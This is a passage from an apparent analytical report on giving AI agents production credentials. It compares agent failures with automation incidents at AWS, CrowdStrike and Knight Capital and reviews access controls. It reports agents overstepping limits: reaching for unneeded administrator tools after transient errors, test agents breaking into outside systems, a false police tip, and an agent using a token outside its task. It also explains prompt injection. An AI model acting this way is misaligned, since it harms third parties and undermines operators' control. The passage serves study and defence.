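Since reviewers miss so much, the middle view relies heavily on being able to undo mistakes. One way is soft delete, which Railway extended to its API after the PocketOS deletion, so that the same deletion request could be undone for 48 hours without any change to the agent or its token.

Crane discovered the PocketOS deletion within a day, so a 48-hour period would have been long enough. It would be too short for a deletion at 6 p.m. on a Friday that nobody noticed until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. A company also has to deny the agent permission to shorten the period or erase the hidden data early.

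Backups protect against deletions that nobody notices in time, as long as the agent can't delete the backups too. At DataTalks.Club, one command deleted the database and its automatic snapshots. To prevent this, a company can keep backups in a separate account, under a credential that neither the agent nor the live system holds. The live system can send new copies to that account but can't delete old ones. If a shop takes 600 orders a day at an even rate and backs up every midnight, a deletion at 6 p.m. still loses 450 orders.

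Staged rollout limits how many customers a bad change reaches. A company releases the change to 1% of customers, watches for errors, and then extends it or goes back to the old version. This works well for new code and many settings, but not for deleting a shared database, which affects every customer at once.

Undoing an agent's action can erase work that other people did afterward. Suppose an agent changes a price at 9 a.m. and an employee corrects it at 10. If someone then restores the 8 a.m. price at 11, the employee's correction disappears. *Can You Undo It?* therefore says companies should check for later changes before reversing anything.

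### What undo cannot reach

Some actions need approval beforehand because no later command can reverse them. If an agent sends a customer list to the wrong address, the company can revoke the agent's access and ask the recipient to delete the file, but it can't confirm that no copy remains. If an agent wrongly tells 10,000 customers that their accounts have closed, some will act on the message before a correction reaches them.

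Payments are slightly different because a company can sometimes get the money back. But it may have to ask the recipient to return a mistaken refund, and a recipient who has already spent the money may refuse.

Wrong values are harder to catch because each change looks small and easy to reverse. Suppose an agent sets a sales tax rate two percentage points too high and nobody notices for three weeks. The company can correct the rate in a minute, but it still has to find every affected order, refund the customers and reissue the invoices. Soft delete doesn't help because the agent deleted nothing, and restoring a backup from before the mistake would erase three weeks of orders.

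## How ordinary automation with powerful credentials fails

Companies gave programs the power to change production systems long before they had AI agents. Some of these programs can take down a cloud provider's services across a region or buy billions of dollars' worth of shares without anyone approving each action. If these programs fail much as agents do, that supports Amazon's claim that any developer tool could have caused the Kiro interruption. The responses to their failures also show whether companies and regulators chose bans or controls.

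### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, AWS's automation deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage affected most services in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region. The Financial Times compared this 15-hour outage with the Kiro interruption.

A program that wants to use DynamoDB first looks up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. Services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS updates them automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two programs that do this. The DNS Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic, and the DNS Enactor puts those plans into effect. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor so that updates continue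 if one fails.

That night, two of the copies interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its old one, without repeating its earlier check.
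4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up of outdated plans and deleted the old plan, which was now in use.

DynamoDB's address record was now empty, and the deletion prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They took 50 minutes to find the cause and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure.

The outage lasted another 12 hours because other automation then failed. The program that manages AWS's physical servers had to reconnect to so many of them that its attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added more work to its queue. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because the network settings for new machines had not arrived. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic removals.

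A second check just before the delayed Enactor wrote its plan would have prevented the overwrite, and a rule against deleting a plan in use would have kept DynamoDB's addresses in place. Narrower permissions would have helped much less, because the Enactor needed to be able to replace those addresses to do its job.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which companies install on their computers to detect attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash stops the whole machine rather than just one program.

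CrowdStrike releases new versions of its Falcon security software and, separately, files of detection rules for it to read. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a version released in February 2024 introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This was harmless at first because the early rules accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never looked up the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value in that field. Falcon tried to look up the missing value and read past the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

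CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule and run the new file through an error-checking program. But the test rules also accepted anything in the last field, and the program assumed that Falcon would receive all 21 values.

The faulty file was live for 78 minutes, Cybersecurity Dive reported, citing a company filing. It crashed more than 8.5 million Windows systems, according to The Stack. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not restore those that had crashed. Ten days after the release, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online.

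CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company already released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to rule files, which the company classed as configuration data rather than code. A customer's machines could therefore receive the faulty file and crash even on an older version, if that version dated from February or later.

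### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The losses pushed it "to the edge of bankruptcy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

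Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained a function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 engineers moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the function.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers. Knight didn't require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed that the eighth server lacked the new code.

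Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days, but this gave no warning because no orders used the setting until the exchange's programme began on 1 August. A staged rollout can reveal a fault only if someone uses the new code at each stage.

When those orders arrived, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete. SMARS made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

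Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no program enforced the limit and the monitoring screen didn't display it. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

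The SEC found that a second technician could have spotted the missing code. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally. Knight limited the prices of orders, but not of those that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212 orders.

Narrower permissions would have done little for Knight, as with AWS's Enactor, because SMARS's job was to send orders. Knight needed limits on how many orders SMARS could send and how much money it could commit. Permissions matter more in CrowdStrike's case, because the same mistake outside the kernel would probably have crashed only Falcon. CrowdStrike says it is moving functions out of the kernel as Windows allows, but it also says much work remains before security software can run without kernel access.

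### Stolen access: Salesloft Drift

A program can also work correctly while someone else uses its credential. In August 2025, an intruder used tokens stolen from Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites, to copy data from hundreds of organisations. Drift's owner, Salesloft, sells it as an AI product, but the intruder could copy the data with the tokens alone, without tricking a language model.

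Companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of customers and support requests. The tokens let Drift use each company's Salesforce account without a password, and Salesloft stored them in its own cloud account. A break-in at Salesloft therefore exposed its customers' Salesforce data as well, as the security company SpecterOps explains in *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025).

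Investigators found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March to June, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud account and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft's September update did not explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

The thefts from Salesforce ran from at least 8 to 18 August. Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. It describes the intruder searching the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems, including AWS. Larsen later told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims.

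One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the attack. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and over the next few days counted records and checked how many requests the system would accept. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft.

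Salesloft cancelled the tokens on 20 August. That day it asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't tell them about the theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the export. Customers sometimes paste Cloudflare tokens into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of them in the copied text. It replaced them all and found no suspicious use.

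Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. A chatbot might need to open a support case or look one up, but it probably doesn't need to export every case. With a narrower token, the intruder might have taken much less. Cloudflare now advises companies to check that every outside application has only the access it needs.

The identity company Okta also used Drift, and the intruder tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. The attempt failed because Okta accepted the token only from approved internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach. Okta sells security products and benefits from this explanation, but it is plausible because a thief usually connects from a different address than the program does. According to CyberScoop, many companies don't set such limits because the work is manual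 and needs help from every supplier.

A company that gives an agent a credential has to protect against both misuse by a thief and mistakes by the agent, and these need different safeguards. Address limits would not have helped AWS, CrowdStrike or Knight, because their programs were all running where they should. A staged rollout or a second technician would not have stopped the Drift thief.

### How common excess access is

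Outsiders can't count how many service accounts exist or how many have more access than they need, and some of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell tools for managing them. The head of one such company, Apono, told The Record that the Drift theft exposed a "systemic blind spot" in how organisations manage the identities of programs. He may be right, but The Record's story doesn't give a figure for how many service accounts have excess access.

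Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that when attackers use stolen passwords on accounts outside a company's central login system, those accounts very often belong to people who have left or are old service accounts. It gives no percentage. Many of these accounts have no clear owner, so nobody notices that they should be closed.

The Drift theft shows how much access one supplier can accumulate, since Salesloft held working tokens for at least 700 organisations. It doesn't show what share of service accounts have excess access, because all the victims used the same product. In a similar theft within months, starting in late October, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another application that companies connect to Salesforce, and used them against an undisclosed number of organisations, according to Okta.

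### Suspension, then controls

None of the four cases led to a lasting ban on automation, but in each one somebody switched something off before adding controls.

| Case | Switched off or withdrawn | Controls added or required |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The DNS Planner and Enactor, worldwide | Protection against applying wrong plans, and limits on how fast other automation can remove capacity or take on work |
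| CrowdStrike | The faulty file | Staged release of rule files, more checks, and customer control over when files arrive |
| Knight Capital | The runaway orders | An outside consultant's review of code releases, order limits and emergency procedures |
| Salesloft Drift | Drift's tokens and its Salesforce app-store listing | At Cloudflare, new credentials for every outside application, weekly replacement and stricter controls |

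AWS said it would fix the fault before turning the DNS automation back on. Cloudflare disconnected every outside application from Salesforce, not just Drift, and then reconnected them one by one. Supporters of exclusion could fairly cite both as examples of keeping a risky program out until the controls are ready. The Five Eyes guidance on agents similarly puts containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

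The lasting controls mostly limit how far a mistake can spread. CrowdStrike now releases rule files in stages, as it already did with new versions of Falcon. AWS is limiting how much capacity one load balancer, which distributes traffic among machines, can remove after failed health checks. The checks can still give wrong results, but those errors will do less damage before an engineer can step in.

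### The Market Access Rule

Knight's was the only one of the three automation failures that involved a law written for this kind of risk. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, nearly two years before Knight's loss. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges and doesn't ban automated trading. The SEC noted that automation increases speed and lowers some costs, but that without controls it can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

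The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The controls apply to customers' orders as well as the broker's own, so a broker can't blame whoever sent a runaway order for failing to stop it. Supporters of access controls want AI agents to be limited in the same way.

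The rule didn't prevent Knight's loss, because Knight hadn't followed it properly. Its staff had listed the company's existing controls, confirmed that the controls worked and concluded that Knight complied. They hadn't asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012, five months before the loss, the chief executive signed a certificate that he believed confirmed compliance.

Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices on the live market and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether others could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised it for limiting its changes to those "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

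Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the company had lost in 45 minutes, so the trading loss probably gave other brokers a stronger reason to act than the penalty did. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised brokers to consider their own controls carefully. One lesson it drew from the order was to have a way to halt a malfunctioning system.

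### How far the precedent applies to agents

Nobody permanently banned these programs even after huge losses, as supporters of access controls can point out, but a ban was hardly practical. AWS could not keep hundreds of thousands of addresses current by hand for long, and brokers could not send millions of orders by telephone. A company considering an agent can usually keep using engineers and scripts, so it gives up less by not using one.

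These programs were also easier to inspect than an agent. CrowdStrike traced its crash to one missing value, added a check for it and said the same failure could not happen again. Engineers can't fix an agent's bad decision this way, because the decision isn't written in any line of code.

Still, inspection helped mainly after the damage was done. Knight left Power Peg on its servers for nine years after it stopped using the code, and CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch for almost five months. The AWS fault appeared only with unusual timing. Engineers could in principle have predicted what these programs would do, but they didn't. Supporters of exclusion overstate the difference between agents and ordinary automation if they assume a company knows what its own scripts will do.

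Rolling back the software didn't reliably help either. At Knight it made the problem worse, and at CrowdStrike it came too late for the machines that had already crashed. Repairing the damage from a faulty release can take days, even when the old version is available within minutes.

These cases don't provide a failure rate to compare with that of agents. AWS lists seven major events from all causes between August 2019 and October 2025, but the list doesn't include how many automated changes its systems made in that time. Seven may be very few for a company of that size, but the list also leaves out smaller failures.

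Most of the controls came after the losses, and at AWS and CrowdStrike customers bore much of the damage. Supporters of exclusion can argue that companies should not learn about agents in the same way. Supporters of access controls can answer that the controls already exist, so companies can give an agent spending limits, automatic stops and staged releases on its first day.

Some of those controls suit agents better than others. A limit on the number of orders would have caught Knight's failure early because the damage built up over 4 million trades. A similar limit would not have saved PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database with a single request. AWS's clean-up program is a closer parallel to PocketOS because it also did its damage with one deletion. A rule against deleting anything in use would have stopped that program, and AWS already has such a rule for storage volumes.

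## What AI agents do that ordinary automation does not

Amazon's explanation of the Kiro interruption treats an AI agent as one more program with a powerful credential. That is accurate for permission checks, because AWS applies a credential's permissions the same way whether a person, a script or an agent sends the request. But companies designed many of their other safeguards for scripts, assuming that an engineer can read the steps beforehand and that the program will do in production what it did in testing.

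The table compares a script, a human operator and an agent that all hold the same credential.

| | Script | Human operator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone list the actions beforehand? | Yes, by reading the code, though engineers often miss things | Only roughly | Only as far as the permissions limit them |
| Does the same input lead to the same act? | Usually, apart from faults of timing | No | Not reliably |
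| Can data turn into instructions? | Yes, through a bug that a programmer can fix | Yes, by deception | Yes, with no known complete fix |
| What happens after a blocked step? | It stops or retries, as written | The person asks, waits or finds another way | It may try another route, including a more powerful one |
| How fast does it act? | Up to thousands of actions a second | Seconds or minutes per action | Often several requests a second |
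| Who answers for the result? | The company that runs it | The person and the employer | The company that runs it, possibly with its suppliers |

### Steps nobody wrote in advance

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to analyse beforehand, because it in effect writes a new one during each task. Some experimental designs make the agent write out the whole task as code first, so that a checker can examine it before anything runs. This suits tasks the agent can plan from the start, but it suits an outage less well because the second step depends on what the first one finds.

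A script's readable steps are a smaller advantage than they seem, as Knight Capital and CrowdStrike found.

An agent can respond differently to identical prompts, so a successful test is weaker evidence of future behavior for an agent than for a script. Developers can reduce the model's randomness, but the logs and files the agent reads will still change.

Variation in a model's responses matters most if a company relies on the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. An ordinary permission check refuses the same unauthorised request every time. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a check that correctly denies unauthorised access only 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

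The same property makes incidents harder to investigate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its report warns that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident difficult to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. CrowdStrike's engineers could trace their crash to a missing value, but someone investigating an agent could rerun the task ten times without reproducing the deletion, and would have to rely on the original logs.

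### Text that becomes an instruction

Ordinary software can also mistake data for instructions. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a field on a website, such as a search box, and the database runs them. For years, programmers have been able to prevent this reliably by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

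David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have a fix like the one for SQL injection. A model receives its developer's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model marks one part as a command and the other as data. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application.

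Developers can label outside text, scan it for attacks, or train models to give it less weight. David C expects these measures to reduce successful attacks but not to stop them all. He is particularly doubtful about blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

He therefore prefers to treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view they can't fully fix a model, so they should assume an attacker will sometimes control it and ask what that attacker could do with its tools.

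In a discussion on X, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out a rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading emails from strangers would get only the tools a company would give to a stranger. Like Meta's Rule of Two, the rule would hamper an agent that reads visitors' text in error logs while repairing an outage.

David C wants fixed limits outside the model, which supports using access controls. He also writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. A company could reasonably say that of its main customer database and keep agents out of it. He gives no measured success rate for attacks, and his argument holds as long as some attacks succeed. But a company would need to measure that rate on its own agent to decide whether the risk is tolerable.

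An agent told to ignore instructions in what it reads would be much less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. An agent summarising one task in a list may find that the task depends on another and sensibly read both. Web browsers face a similar problem with code from other sites, but they can identify which site the code came from and confine it. Agents often lack good information about where an instruction came from.

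### Choosing a stronger tool than the job needs

When a command fails, a script does whatever its author wrote for that situation, but the agent at PocketOS looked for another credential. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) examines how common such behaviour is by measuring how often agents use a more powerful tool than a task requires.

The researchers generated 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases and infrastructure. In each, the agent had a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete it. Three tools had narrow permissions. The other three did more than the task required, for instance by using administrator powers, skipping a safety check or exposing extra data. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the narrow tools were sufficient, because an agent does nothing wrong by choosing a powerful tool it needs.

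Each narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the agent called it, and worked on the next call. The powerful tools worked immediately. Agents had up to five turns, and the researchers counted every scenario in which an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the narrow ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst, the small model Qwen3-8B, did it in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. These are the results for the two fields closest to production work:

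| Model | Database scenarios | Infrastructure scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 51.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 42.2% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 26.5% | 46.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.0% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| GLM-5 | 6.0% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.2% | 7.1% |

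Errors made the agents much more likely to escalate. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only five scenarios. It turned to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool, and in another 35 after trying two. In one scenario, a user asked a small model to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal tool returned a message that it was briefly unavailable and that the agent should try again. The agent instead used an administrator's tool that bypassed the usual constraints to enrol the student.

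General safety training didn't reliably stop models from using unnecessarily powerful tools. After one such course of training, a small Qwen model refused far more harmful requests, but its use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For a similar Mistral model, the rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Learning to refuse harmful requests is evidently different from learning to choose the less powerful of two tools for a harmless task.

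The researchers also instructed agents to prefer narrow tools and to retry at the same level before escalating. This reduced the problem, but it helped less once the narrow tools began to fail, which is when an operator would most want agents to follow the instructions.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers trained three small Qwen models on nearly 2,000 worked examples, then rewarded them for finishing with narrow tools and penalised them for escalating early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the best of the three reached 18.9%. Their scores on general tests barely changed. But in both the training and the test, a narrow tool fails once and then works. The models may partly have learned that pattern, which doesn't always hold in practice because real tools sometimes stay broken.

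Yang and colleagues' study shows that an agent may use a permission it doesn't need after nothing worse than a dropped connection. The agents broke no rules, because they had permission to use all six tools. A company can prevent this particular failure by not offering the powerful tool. The study didn't test people, so it can't show that agents escalate more readily than tired engineers do.

### Speed and responsibility

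Speed distinguishes AI agents from people more than from scripts. In 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to attack around 30 organisations. At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could match, according to Anthropic's statement in SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025). Knight's trading software was far faster, averaging nearly 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes.

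Companies stop a fast script with automatic limits, and could do the same with an agent, but it is harder to know what to limit because an agent can switch from one kind of action to another in the time a person takes to read an alert. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. They also doubted that disconnecting one machine would always be enough, because an agent may be working through several connected services at once.

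An employee who deletes a database may lose a job over it, but nobody can dismiss or fine a script or an AI agent. The company that runs the software answers for the damage, as Knight did to the SEC. The law can also leave a gap when an agent causes harm. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) pointed out that Pennsylvania's law against knowingly giving police a false report specifies "a person".

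Several companies may also share the blame for one agent's action. At PocketOS, Cursor supplied the tool, Anthropic the model and Railway the deletion interface, while Crane had created the token. The Five Eyes guidance lists accountability among its five kinds of risk (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). Participants at the NIST workshop wanted contracts to specify more clearly what each supplier must do and whom it must notify after an incident.

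### Closer to staff than to software

On four of the six points, an agent with a credential is more like an employee than a script. A company can't list an employee's actions in advance or count on the same response twice. Employees also fall for deceptive emails and look for ways around obstacles. Companies manage these risks with separate accounts and second signatures, which suit agents better than a code review does.

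The comparison between agents and employees fails where a company relies on the employee having something to lose, or on a colleague noticing that something looks odd. It also fails when a company runs many copies of an agent. A con artist who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, but text that hijacks one copy of an agent will probably work on other copies of the same model with the same tools, so 50 copies don't provide 50 independent judgements.

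### Agents under test that reached outside systems

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing reached other organisations' systems. These agents were not doing ordinary work for customers, and in some of the tests the laboratories had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

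In September, OpenAI apologised after an agent hacked a Medicare health data portal in Australia. Geo News calls this the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website. Its report doesn't give the date of the intrusion, so it is unclear how long it went unnoticed.

On 9 October, Anthropic described a series of incidents, many involving the websites of federal, state and local agencies. In two cases its models obtained public data without paying the usual fee, and in another a model used a university's public tool through an obscure flaw. The false murder tip dated from 18 July. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about ten weeks later, and told Philadelphia police in October. The police said their system had flagged the tip as spam and that they had no evidence of unauthorised access or compromised data.

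In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but hadn't explicitly forbidden it to submit forms. A person would probably have understood that sending the police a false tip wasn't allowed.

The laboratories had not given these agents permission to access the systems they entered, but the agents got in anyway. Fully excluding agents therefore requires a company both to refuse them credentials and to ensure that they have no network path to production. The agents in these cases evidently had a path to the outside. Banning agents internally would not have helped the victims, Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police, because the agents belonged to someone else.

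A company that looks up what a credential allows will underestimate the blast radius if the agent can find a flaw that gives it more access. An inventory of OpenAI's permissions, for example, would not have listed Hugging Face's servers. The cases therefore count at least as much against the other side, which holds that a company can work out the blast radius from the credential.

How far this applies to everyday agents is uncertain. OpenAI had set its agents a hacking test, so breaking into a computer was close to their assigned work. It is much further from the work of a coding agent asked to reduce a storage bill. However, the Philadelphia model filled in a form that any member of the public could use. This wasn't an attack, and no permission check prevented it.

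### Expecting agents to find the gaps

A week after Anthropic's disclosure, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published advice on such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. (The document uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI.) The agencies say some of the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

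They tell organisations to build controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Security teams have long assumed this of attackers, and the advice extends the assumption to a company's own tools. Small mistakes therefore matter more. A forgotten token in a project folder may sit unused for years if only scripts run nearby, but an agent may find and use it.

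The recommended controls combine exclusion and access control. An organisation should limit each agent's access to what its task needs and, where possible, let it contact only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway. It should also restrict communication between agents and have a quick way to shut them down. The agencies also include clear written instructions, but as one measure among ten technical ones.

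The National Law Review summarises later practices for when the controls fail: keeping the agents away from the monitoring logs, planting decoys that reveal an escape, and pausing similar agents as well as the one that misbehaved. Before restarting, the organisation should check that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

The agencies also define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or controls. They exclude prompt injection because an attacker gave the instruction. The PocketOS incident would probably qualify, since the agent used a token from outside its task. The DataTalks.Club deletion probably wouldn't, because Grigorev agreed to it.

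According to one of their examples, an agent that exploits "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" can still cause a control incident. Amazon presented the Kiro interruption as a problem of access control and not of AI autonomy, but under this definition it could be both. Whether it was both depends on what the engineers had told Kiro to do, which is not public.

The advice concentrates on the organisations running the agents. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes works for a security vendor, which has an interest in that conclusion. The practices do ask organisations to notify affected parties and share timelines with them, but they are voluntary, so a victim can't count on either.

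### Checking Amazon's error rate

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That could be true even if every difference described in this section is real, because agents may fail in stranger ways than staff and scripts without failing more often. They may also avoid some mistakes that tired people make.

To check the claim, Amazon would need to count all production changes, and the harmful ones, made by agents, staff and scripts doing similar jobs. Its logs would have to distinguish an agent's changes from those of the engineer running it. Amazon should also record how much damage each failure caused and any attempts that a control blocked, because an agent with tight permissions could have few failures only because controls stopped its harmful changes.

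Detecting a difference between staff and agents would take a large number of changes. Suppose staff cause damage once in 10,000 changes and agents do so twice as often. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), Amazon would need about 230,000 comparable changes from each group, with roughly 23 harmful changes expected from staff and 46 from agents. A team that made 1,000 changes with each would most likely see no damage from either, and could accurately report that it found no evidence of a difference.

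## How access controls for agents work and where they fail

A company can tolerate an unreliable agent if its access controls keep most of the agent's mistakes away from live data. Whether they do depends on which controls the company uses and what each can detect.

Suppose an online shop lets an agent correct order records in its live database. When a customer reports a mistyped delivery address, the support desk opens a ticket and the agent fixes the record. The shop may limit the agent's access with an identity check, a token that expires, a broker that holds the database password, a policy on individual tool calls and a network filter. A log records what happened.

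Security engineers used most of these controls long before AI agents existed, but the standards for applying them to agents are unfinished. In February 2026, NIST asked companies how to identify agents and withdraw their keys, among other things, in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026). It received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, sets out ten principles based partly on those responses. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten, Biometric Update reports. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

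### A separate identity for the agent

When the agent asks for access, it presents proof of its identity, and an identity system identifies the agent and the person it is working for. If the agent has its own account, the shop can give it fewer permissions than the support staff have, and can shut it off without locking anyone out. The log then records a changed order as the agent's action on behalf of a particular employee, rather than as the employee's own.

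People commonly share their own logins with AI agents, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026. NIST wants each agent's identity tied to that of the user or system that operates it. Existing standards can do much of this. OAuth, for example, lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password, and SPIFFE gives running programs identities that other programs can verify cryptographically.

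This doesn't help with outside agents that log in with a customer's password. Booth and colleagues limited NIST's first effort to agents inside a company and postponed work on outside agents from untrusted sources.

Identifying an agent also doesn't establish what it is allowed to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority to make a particular request.

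### Credentials that expire with the task

Once the shop knows which agent is asking, a credential issuer decides what access to grant and for how long. It might give the order agent a token that allows changes to delivery addresses for 20 minutes. If someone finds the token in a log the next day, it will have expired.

Long-lived tokens are popular because they are the quickest way to get an agent running, but NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is to tie the token to a secret key, so that the sender also has to prove it holds the key. That would stop a thief who copied only the token, but it may do less against an agent on the same computer, which might be able to use the key too. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

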